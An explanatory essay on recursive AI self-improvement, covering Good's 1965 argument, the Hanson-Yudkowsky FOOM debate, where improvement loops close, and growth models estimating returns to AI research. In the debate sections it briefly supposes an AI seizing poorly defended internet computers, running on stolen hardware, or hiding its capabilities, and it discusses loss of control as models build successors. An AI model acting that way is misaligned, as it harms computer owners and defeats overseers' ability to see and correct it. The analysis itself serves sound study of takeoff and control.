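# Recursive AI improvement as a process spread across many firms, models and tools

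## What recursive improvement is and where it can take place

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make better AI, which then helps with the next round. The idea dates from the 1960s and stayed speculative for about half a century, but it now partly describes how AI is built. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Early writers pictured one machine that improves itself and leaves everyone else behind. The process can also take place within a company of people and software agents, or across many firms that sell each other chips, models and tools, with no single firm carrying out every step.

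### Good's argument of 1965

The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would have to build only the first one, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

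As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the explosion requires the design process to repeat, a step Good left implicit. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. But repetition alone is not enough. Suppose the first machine improves on itself by ten points on some scale, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, so their sum never passes 20. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", quoted in Yudkowsky's (2013) *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, rules this out. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good took something like this for granted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects his "unquestionably"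 because the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input holds the loop back.

Good's argument also compares one machine with one human being, but no single person builds modern AI. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, who depend on chips, data and published results from elsewhere. A machine that outdid the best individual researcher would not necessarily outdo all of them together, and it would still need chips. Many copies of the machine might match the researchers' combined work, but only if its owner had enough computing power to run them.

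### Broad and narrow definitions

Writers use the term recursive self-improvement in very different senses. Ord's definition is among the broadest. It covers systems that edit their own files and systems that build an entirely new successor, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does everything, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) allows humans to help but requires the system to take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for further improvement.

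Recursive improvement needs a broad definition if it is to cover improvement spread across many firms, because a narrow one excludes that case from the start. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that the "self" in self-improvement is purely structural. It means only that the process feeds back into itself, whatever kind of thing is improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the same point as a formula, in which recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself. The loop can pass through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

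Cunningham and colleagues note that some versions of the broad definition would fit almost any technology in human history. They therefore set the term aside and define four narrower ones.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs later become its inputs. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. This loop ran for decades without causing runaway improvement.

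AI research is *automatable* when AI working on its own can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Actual automation may come later, because firms can be slow to change and regulators can require people to stay in the process.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as human labour and training hardware stay fixed. If progress speeds up in a year when a company doubles its stock of chips, the extra chips may explain it. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because a laboratory staffed entirely by machines could still run short of good ideas.

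Cunningham and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects this; the mathematical model would stop matching reality before then. Chan and colleagues use the phrase for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which has the advantage of being observable. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes ever better AI developing its successors faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so by the standard of Cunningham and colleagues it involves no self-sustaining acceleration. People who expect the same future may therefore disagree about whether to call it an intelligence explosion.

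### Computing, algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

AI developers use computing power in three ways. *Training computing* goes into the long run that sets a new model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Experimental computing* goes into trial runs, which test ideas and do not directly produce a model for release. *Inference computing* runs a finished model, for example to answer customers or to write code for the developer's own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. An automated researcher would use inference computing to think and experimental computing to test its ideas, so having more inference computing would not remove the need for experimental computing.

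*Algorithmic efficiency* doubles when the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. For someone with a fixed stock of chips, a gain in efficiency has much the same effect as owning more chips.

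Genewein and colleagues combine that effect with two others. They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. Each factor is uncertain, but only the growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from the people who write AI algorithms. Chip makers improve the hardware, and investors and customers provide the money.

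Economists measure how strongly one of these quantities affects another using *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental computing brought 0.4% more algorithmic improvements, the elasticity would be 0.4. The elasticities of the links in a loop multiply, so one weak link can weaken the whole loop. The growth equations used to determine when feedback sustains itself build on this.

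### Four places where the loop can close

The critic Eryk Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he doubts that gains on automatically checkable tasks such as coding will supply everything else a self-improving system needs, and he argues that where we draw a system's boundary affects what we think it can do. One workable boundary is the smallest unit that contains the whole feedback loop. That unit is the *locus* of improvement, and there are four main candidates.

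The strictest example of recursive improvement within one system is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the change is beneficial. As Genewein and colleagues note, the machine would need complete knowledge of itself to produce such proofs, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. More recent work starts from language models. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine among agents that rewrite their own code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a coding agent that revises its orchestration code, the software around a language model that manages its instructions and tools. In such a loop,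 the agent edits the code, tests the new version on a set of tasks, keeps it if the results are better, and has it make the next edit. The paper separates changes that merely persist from changes to the procedure that produces and admits later changes. The second kind is recursive in the full sense. An agent that edits only its orchestration code does not change the underlying model, and the next big gain may come from whoever trains a better one.

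AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, came closer to a closed loop of self-improvement. Its neural network guided a search that found better moves than the network could alone, and training on those moves improved the network. The rules of each game determined who had won. AI research has no equivalent way to judge results, and Genewein and colleagues list the lack of fast, reliable evaluation among the main reasons self-improvement might stall.

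**One company.** *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Anthropic's essay shows how people and agents share this work inside one firm. Staff mostly choose the problems and decide which results to trust. Claude writes much of the code and runs experiments whose goals someone has specified, while an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs. The work goes into the next Claude, which the staff then use. The company contains this whole loop, though no single agent does, as long as it has enough chips and electricity. Anthropic names chip fabrication and power grid expansion as possible limits on progress.

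**The AI industry and its chip makers.** Here AI tools help engineers design a chip, a manufacturer produces it, data centres install it, developers train stronger models on it, and those models help design the next chip. Genewein and colleagues point to parts of this loop that already exist, such as AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better programs and has found optimisations for circuits in production chips. Software tools, simulators and proofs can also contribute to the loop, because the next user doesn't have to produce them again. Specialisation can free resources that a group of agents then reinvests, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how much this will matter, because present groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

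**The whole economy.** Better AI raises output, higher output pays for more computing, and more computing makes better AI. Growth also generates training data. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI could in principle accelerate without better algorithms, purely because a richer economy buys more hardware. The same equations can also describe a single AI firm, with output standing for its revenue. The improved models then accumulate inside the firm, but the loop still runs through customers and suppliers outside it. Investors currently carry much of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI companies' budgets depend more on expectations than on current revenue.

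### What the locus leaves open

The locus of a loop is where it closes, which doesn't determine how fast it runs. An agent might edit its own code for a year and gain almost nothing, while a worldwide market of AI firms that adopt each other's advances within weeks might be transformed in the same year. Yudkowsky expected a single system to pull ahead, but he also asked whether a global population of AIs could reach the critical point together. His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, modelled a world economy that doubles within months. In practice, locus and speed are somewhat connected. Chan and colleagues explain that a developer can use a software improvement almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. The loop inside a company is therefore faster than the loop through chip factories, but this is because factories are slow, not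 because more firms are involved. A loop that runs through software shared freely between firms could also be fast.

The amount of work humans do also varies independently. A company can contain the whole loop while its staff make every important decision, and it could still do so with no staff left. In an economy-wide loop, machines might do all the AI research while people still ran the power stations, or the other way round. "Humans in the loop" therefore means little without saying where in the loop they are. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for specifying both the degree and the location of human involvement.

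Ownership is the easiest of these to misread. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computing could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. If these agents were copies of one model working on one company's servers, they would have one owner and the locus would still be the company, even though they might look like a society. Genewein and colleagues contrast such centrally steered collectives with agents that coordinate through auctions and prices. If thousands of people each run their own copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and let it improve its own code in isolation, there are thousands of separate loops, each inside one system. The locus widens only when the owners start to exchange the improvements and build on them.

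### Alignment and control

Two more terms come from AI safety research. A system is *aligned* when it pursues what its principals intend. Its principals are the people or organisations it acts for. People have *control* over a system when they can limit what it does or stop it, whatever it pursues. They may have full control over a badly aligned program on an isolated computer, but be unable to switch off a well-aligned one that has spread too widely.

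Both ideas are simplest when one developer trains one successor at a time. Anthropic's essay describes a risk in that setting, where the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. The developer can at least say whose intentions are supposed to count, and its staff can halt the training run. When the loop passes through a chip designer, a cloud provider, several model developers and their customers, each of them has its own intentions and can halt only its own part. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines oversight as requiring an actor to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. A company could meet that standard for all its own work and still not know what its improvements lead to elsewhere.

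## The debate over whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson, who wrote for the same blog, argued for weeks about whether a single AI could improve itself until it outmatched everyone else combined. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later essays. Both men thought machine intelligence would greatly speed up economic growth. Yudkowsky expected a rise, which he called "FOOM", that was fast, taking weeks or even hours, and local, leaving one system far more capable than anything else. Most of his critics disputed the speed, but Hanson mainly disputed that the rise would be local.

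### Why Yudkowsky expected a local rise

Yudkowsky distinguishes improving a product from improving the system that makes the improvements. People have spent thousands of years improving their tools and sciences with brains that stayed much the same. But if programmers asked an AI to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI itself used such an algorithm, it could install the better version and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting interest. A bondholder who spends the $10 in interest a bond pays each year keeps receiving $10 a year, while one who buys more bonds with the interest gets exponential growth, because each year's gain is proportional to what they hold. Human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially with unchanging brains, so he expects faster growth once the brains improve too.

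Yudkowsky also expects self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up by perhaps 50% by processing its own code once, but further passes add nothing. Eurisko, a 1980s program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes and then stalled. But a small difference can determine which outcome occurs. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons and grows if it releases 1.0006. Yudkowsky thinks gentle growth is unlikely because diminishing returns would have to cancel the feedback almost exactly. He offers only a qualitative argument and doubts that any equations could predict the path.

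Yudkowsky's evidence that returns do not diminish steeply comes from evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not slow drastically as it approached human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four is far too small to show this. Evolution also did not aim at scientific ability, so its pace is weak evidence of how hard it will be for engineers to build a system that has it.

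An AI might also suddenly acquire more hardware, by renting it or by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Every later improvement would then run on thousands of times as many machines.

Hundreds of firms could use better AI to build better AI and grow explosively together. One system would outgrow the rest only if improvements were hard to move from one AI to another, and Yudkowsky argued that they are. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will form their own internal concepts of it, and neither can simply read the other's. In 2008 rival projects also used incompatible designs, so an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built differently. AIs that could translate between designs would also be able to do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

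In a comment during the debate, Yudkowsky described three possible "tech landscapes". If the landscape is smooth, nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares. If it is somewhat steep, a participant who doesn't share can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing keeps the leader's portion small. If it contains cliffs, one more discovery can let a participant take over, even if everyone has shared everything so far. A participant can also leave the sharing arrangement, keep reading what others publish, and add private advances. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the middle case and AI to the last.

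Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs traded improvements freely, an economy of AIs could displace humanity without any one AI winning. Biological brains could not install the improvements, so people would resemble a country that cannot adopt new technology.

### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Some tools help people improve other tools, and these relations can form cycles, as when better machine tools make better measuring instruments, which make better machine tools. Where the cycles are short and the help is strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly, but these bursts usually end. Hanson counts at most three such bursts in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool claims to have found another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive,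 until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He foresaw what computer tools would look like long before almost anyone else, and his team spent years building them. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

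Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software gave the team better tools, but its members still designed the next version with the same brains. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how much an AI would gain by redesigning itself. By 2011 Hanson thought the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into thinking in general. If there are a few big ones, the first team to find one could use it to find the next before anyone else caught up, but no team will find more than a fraction of them if there are thousands of small ones.

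Hanson's evidence for many small insights comes from research on innovation. The research group AI Impacts summarises his view that progress is not "lumpy" in any academic field, measured by how often researchers cite each paper, and that most innovation consists of many small advances with an occasional bigger one. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded, he added that economic models sometimes contain feedback that could produce very rapid growth, but that this rarely happens in practice. Both points make a local explosion less likely, though they can't rule it out. Yudkowsky's scenario requires only that a few large insights come close together once, and he has in mind the kind of bigger innovation that Hanson agrees happens occasionally.

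Hanson also considered what makes one competitor finish far ahead of the rest. The gap widens when past wins bring more resources or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms buy inputs from each other, when information leaks, and when competitors share standards that let them use what leaks. He thinks history has moved toward narrower gaps. When humans acquired culture, chimpanzees could neither copy them nor trade with them, but latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains. That trend rests on only three transitions, however, and Yudkowsky found farming and industry poor guides to AI because neither changed how brains work.

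In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the idea that one project might gain a decisive lead, and Hanson again explained why he found it implausible. He argued that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, which requires thousands of good software modules. A small project would therefore have to improve thousands of things faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying to improve them. Feedback wouldn't help unless it worked better inside the project than outside, and a project that hid its advances would earn nothing from them. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining that a blacksmith will create it in his workshop.

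These objections are strongest against a tiny project. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a typical scenario in which a single system and its small team begin with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". Hanson put the gap between one person and the whole world at about ten orders of magnitude, which is about 33 doublings. But a company already doing a fifth of the world's AI research would need only two doublings, relative to its rivals, to match their combined research. That would not let it take over the world economy, but the argument about the blacksmith would no longer apply to its lead in AI.

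### When a project gains more by trading

Both men assumed something about trade. Yudkowsky's AI improves fastest by working on itself, while for Hanson any project that cuts itself off gives up more than it gains. A simple model by Ben Hoffman shows what this choice depends on. In the model, an AI's intelligence *I* depends on its hardware *H*, which it can buy, and its software *S*, which it can best write for itself:

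I = Hᵃ × Sᵇ

The exponents a and b are the elasticities of intelligence with respect to hardware and software. Hoffman assumes that improving either input alone brings diminishing returns, so both exponents are below one. The AI spends part of its effort on its own software and the rest on paid work, which earns money for hardware. A more intelligent AI is more productive at both.

The AI grows fastest in the long run if it gives a share b/(a+b) of its effort to software, which is half when the exponents a and b are equal. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the split, because the AI gets more hardware for the same hours of paid work but still needs both inputs.

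In an example with equal exponents of 0.5 for hardware and software, two AIs start with one unit of each. The "trader" divides its effort evenly between the two, while the "hermit" works only on its own software. Full effort at the starting level would add one unit of either input per period. Both AIs improve at the same rate at first. After two periods, the trader has an intelligence of about 2.7 and the hermit 2. After ten, the trader is at about 148 and the hermit at 6. The hermit's software keeps improving, but it runs on the same hardware, so each improvement adds less and its intelligence grows only linearly.

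Self-sufficiency becomes more attractive as b rises. If b were above one, software alone could sustain accelerating growth on fixed hardware. Buying hardware would still speed up growth, but an AI with a strong reason to stay hidden could do without it. A large stock of unused or stolen computers would have a similar effect for a while, which is why Yudkowsky's point about the internet matters so much to his case. Selling could also cost more than it earns if customers learn enough from the product to copy it.

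If outside investors pay for the hardware, an AI can put all its own effort into software. It would then look like Yudkowsky's self-improver to anyone watching its work, even though others supplied all its chips. Present AI companies are partly in this position because they rely heavily on investors.

The model also weakens Hanson's case. In it, a company can buy all its chips and still outgrow everyone it trades with, because rivals can buy the same chips but not its software. If developers published or licensed their algorithms, a rival could quickly assemble an equally good AI and a single winner would be unlikely. Hanson's case for economy-wide growth therefore requires software improvements to spread, by sale or by leak, as well as trade in hardware.

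### Continuous growth and bounded services

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that AI would lead to runaway growth but argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that the world would feel its effects beforehand. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his testable forecast that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that people who can build something impressive could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should come before AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

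Yudkowsky answered that steady progress on some underlying measure can have sudden effects. In the article's example, an AI's IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything. Output might also show no sign of the change beforehand, because regulators can keep useful products off the market and an AI might hide what it can do.

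Yudkowsky also argued that the step from ape to human shows that a modest change in brains can unlock a huge range of abilities. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would find such improvements early. That is a good reason not to rely on the chimpanzee case, though Yudkowsky countered that evolution never selected human brains for building nuclear plants, yet they turned out general enough to do it.

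In his forecast, Christiano describes the shape of growth but says little about who will produce it. One firm could pull away along a smooth curve if it grew faster than the others. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a rival on the same path. The leader is about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI research as a collection of tasks that separate AI services can take over, such as proposing designs, preparing data or testing results. Each service does a bounded job. Together they speed up the development of AI, including new services, so improvement leads to further improvement even though no service rewrites itself or pursues a long-term goal of its own. General ability belongs to the whole collection, which can develop a service for any new task.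 This reliance on many services contrasts with Drexler's earlier vision of highly independent molecular factories. In an essay reprinted in the debate, Hanson had listed that vision among futurists' "dreams of autarky", the belief that future systems will depend on each other much less than present ones do.

Drexler's model shows that recursive improvement does not require a single self-improving agent. But it does not specify who owns the services, and one company could run all of them in its own data centre. Integrated agents might also work better than chains of narrow services. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system able to do biology research at a human level would need so many general abilities that it could learn other jobs.

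### Whether earlier leaps in intelligence were social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single mind improving itself alone is almost certainly wrong. Earlier leaps in intelligence, they write, came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood, as when a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. The authors expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and they want institutions with defined roles, similar to courts and markets, to keep those agents in check.

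Evans and colleagues report the same pattern inside two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They say these steps resemble a discussion in which different perspectives question and correct each other. When they strengthened this conversational behaviour, accuracy on hard problems improved. The behaviour appeared when developers rewarded base models only for correct answers, without training them to hold such discussions.

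This is good evidence that something like debate helps reasoning, but we can infer little from it about where improvement will take place, because the whole debate happens within one model, on hardware that one company can own. A company could likewise have many copies of one model criticise each other's research and still outgrow everyone else.

The historical argument has a similar gap. People had to cooperate partly because nobody can copy a brain, enlarge it tenfold or transfer what it knows before it dies. A developer can copy a trained model and run it on more hardware. In 2008 Yudkowsky had already objected to treating groups as naturally superior. He argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who read each other's papers are not the same as one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly. No such scientist exists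 to measure, so the objection shows only that the human case may not carry over to AI.

The human example also fits Hanson's account of the chimpanzees. Humans developed culture together, but other apes gained nothing from it because they couldn't take part. A leap can be the work of many members of a group and still be local from the point of view of outsiders. How those outsiders fare depends on whether they can copy or buy the results.

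Some of this constraint also applies to AI. Language models learned from the writing of millions of people, and a company that cut itself off would lose new data of that kind, along with the many users who find faults and uses that its staff miss. Evans and colleagues also note that effective groups rely on specialisation and structured disagreement. Copies of one model may not provide enough of either. Isolation would therefore have real disadvantages, but we cannot tell from history how large they would be for machines.

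### What general-purpose models have shown

The debate took place before modern language models, so many of its predictions can be checked against how those models developed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was current, goes through the predictions one by one and finds that Hanson did slightly better.

Hanson did best on sharing. He had said that new technologies begin with a wide range of designs and then converge on a few. Most leading AI models now use neural networks, usually transformers, so an improvement to transformers can help with speech and images as well as text, whoever found it. Readers disputed this verdict in the comments. One wrote that it seemed close to impossible for two language models to exchange their internal knowledge directly. Another agreed that the point should go to Yudkowsky and added that developers mostly retrain AI systems without reusing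 anything. A model can learn from another's outputs, but this is more like a student learning from a teacher than the direct exchange Yudkowsky had in mind. He was therefore partly right about the models. But the methods for building them spread much more easily, which undermines his main reason for expecting gains to stay with whoever made them. Rivals still have to find out about an improvement before they can use it, and a company can keep it secret.

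Yudkowsky's predictions were least accurate on computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human one. Instead, large neural networks took off in 2012, when researchers trained one called AlexNet on graphics chips, and the computation used in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. That fits Hanson's view that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

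According to the same article, Yudkowsky later attributed this dependence on computing to the limits of human researchers rather than to a basic fact of computer science. If he is right, an AI that understood intelligence better could progress with far less hardware, and local takeoff would become more plausible again. Progress by human researchers cannot refute him. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which shows that better methods can replace a great deal of hardware. But companies have used the savings to train larger models and have kept buying more chips.

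Yudkowsky was right to reject the idea of an economy of specialised AIs in which no single one could do what a person does. When the article appeared, it described the evidence on this point as still thin. Since then, the same general-purpose models have come to write most of the code inside AI companies and run experiments for their researchers. AI research may consist of many bounded tasks, as Drexler described, but one underlying model can perform a large share of them.

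Yudkowsky was also right that AI would arrive before emulations of scanned human brains, and that Cyc, Lenat's attempt to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, would not lead to general intelligence. Hanson had been more optimistic about both. In 2014 Hanson was still suggesting that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow.

The record is mixed on how much AI systems need accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days without any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good design does not need centuries of human knowledge. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information, started from records of human play, and language models rely on enormous amounts of human writing. The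 evidence so far favours Hanson for general-purpose systems.

In 2008 Yudkowsky also listed the paths he considered possible. On one that he thought less likely than the others, programmers with only partial insight use huge amounts of hardware to push a system smoothly up towards average human ability, while the system adds little to its own improvement. He said this path would count against him to some degree. General-purpose models followed roughly that path until they began to do much of the coding. He also named an outcome he thought should not happen, in which researchers push such a system past the level of a very smart human and it still improves only smoothly, without ever understanding its own workings well enough to set off an explosion. At Anthropic people still choose most of the research problems. If models take over that work too and the pace of improvement still rises only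 smoothly, his prediction will have failed.

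## When feedback across software, chips and output sustains itself

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, and he doubted that any equation could predict which. Economists have since derived conditions that separate the two outcomes, starting from Charles Jones's 1995 model of research across the economy. Its simplest form covers one technology, but it can be extended to several technologies where advances in one speed up the others, and then to the money that pays for them. The extension matters for improvement spread across many firms because technologies that would each slow down alone can accelerate together.

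### The Jones equation

The model relates the flow of new ideas to the current research effort R and to the level of technology A that earlier research has reached:

flow of new ideas = R^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ is at most one and accounts for effort wasted when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

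The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of the technology, R^λ / A^β. If β is one and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, names two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data collected on the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

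With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. AI companies have avoided this by adding researchers and computing power. If they increase research effort by 10% a year, the technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times 10%, the rate at which the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, the technology grows by 20% a year, and if r is 0.5, it grows by 5%.

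Steady progress alone doesn't show how strong the feedback is, because the effort needed to sustain that progress may have grown rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues note that this has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Replacing researchers with AI

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate A^(λ−β), which rises as the technology improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above one.

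With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, for example, r is 1.6. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23%, so the next doubling takes 19% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes just under ten months, and infinitely many doublings would occur within about 5.3 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The AI still does all the work of improving itself, but it improves more and more slowly. If r is exactly one, each doubling takes the same amount of time.

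Cunningham and colleagues describe the same condition in terms of elasticities. Better technology affects the flow of new ideas directly, with an elasticity of 1−β, and through the AI labour it makes available, with an elasticity of λ. Progress accelerates when the two elasticities add up to more than one. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still raise the total above one.

### Estimates of r

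Estimating r requires the growth rates of the technology and of the research effort behind it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues give the resulting central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research and nothing else held progress back.

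The ranges around these estimates are wide and include values above and below one. Counting papers is also a poor way to track which research contributed to progress. Language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. Their developers took this idea largely from computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses the effort behind it. Ho and Whitfill tried a different measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing, but it misses the academic research that OpenAI drew on. They suspect that the true returns may be higher than measured. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would mean that the same progress took less growth in effort.

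That correction applies to the whole field. For a single company, the error is probably in the opposite direction, although Ho and Whitfill don't discuss this. A company cut off from everyone else's ideas would presumably have made less progress with the same staff and chips. An r above one, measured while the company was freely using others' ideas, is therefore weak evidence that it could accelerate on its own.

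From late 2022, OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so Ho and Whitfill give its growth a weight of two-thirds and estimate that total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Over the same period, the algorithmic efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. The model uses logarithmic growth rates, which are 1.1 for efficiency and 1.15 for effort. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues use similar data and get about one.

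These figures depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models and tenfold a year for the whole development process. If the growth of effort is unchanged, the lower figure gives an r of about 0.8 and the higher one an r of about 2.

All of this assumes that AI researchers can fully replace the combined effort of people and experimental computing. If they replace only the people, and the computing for experiments stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective returns are only a third as large, so even 1.9 falls to about 0.6. The evidence on how much progress researchers can make without extra experiments is weak. The Jones model may also fail at such speeds, because Jones designed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how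 much research can happen at once, so in the model an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistics on past progress will add little, and they propose experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

### When AI can do only some of the research

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This seems implausible, and the assumption makes millions of copies of a mediocre AI look more useful than they would be.

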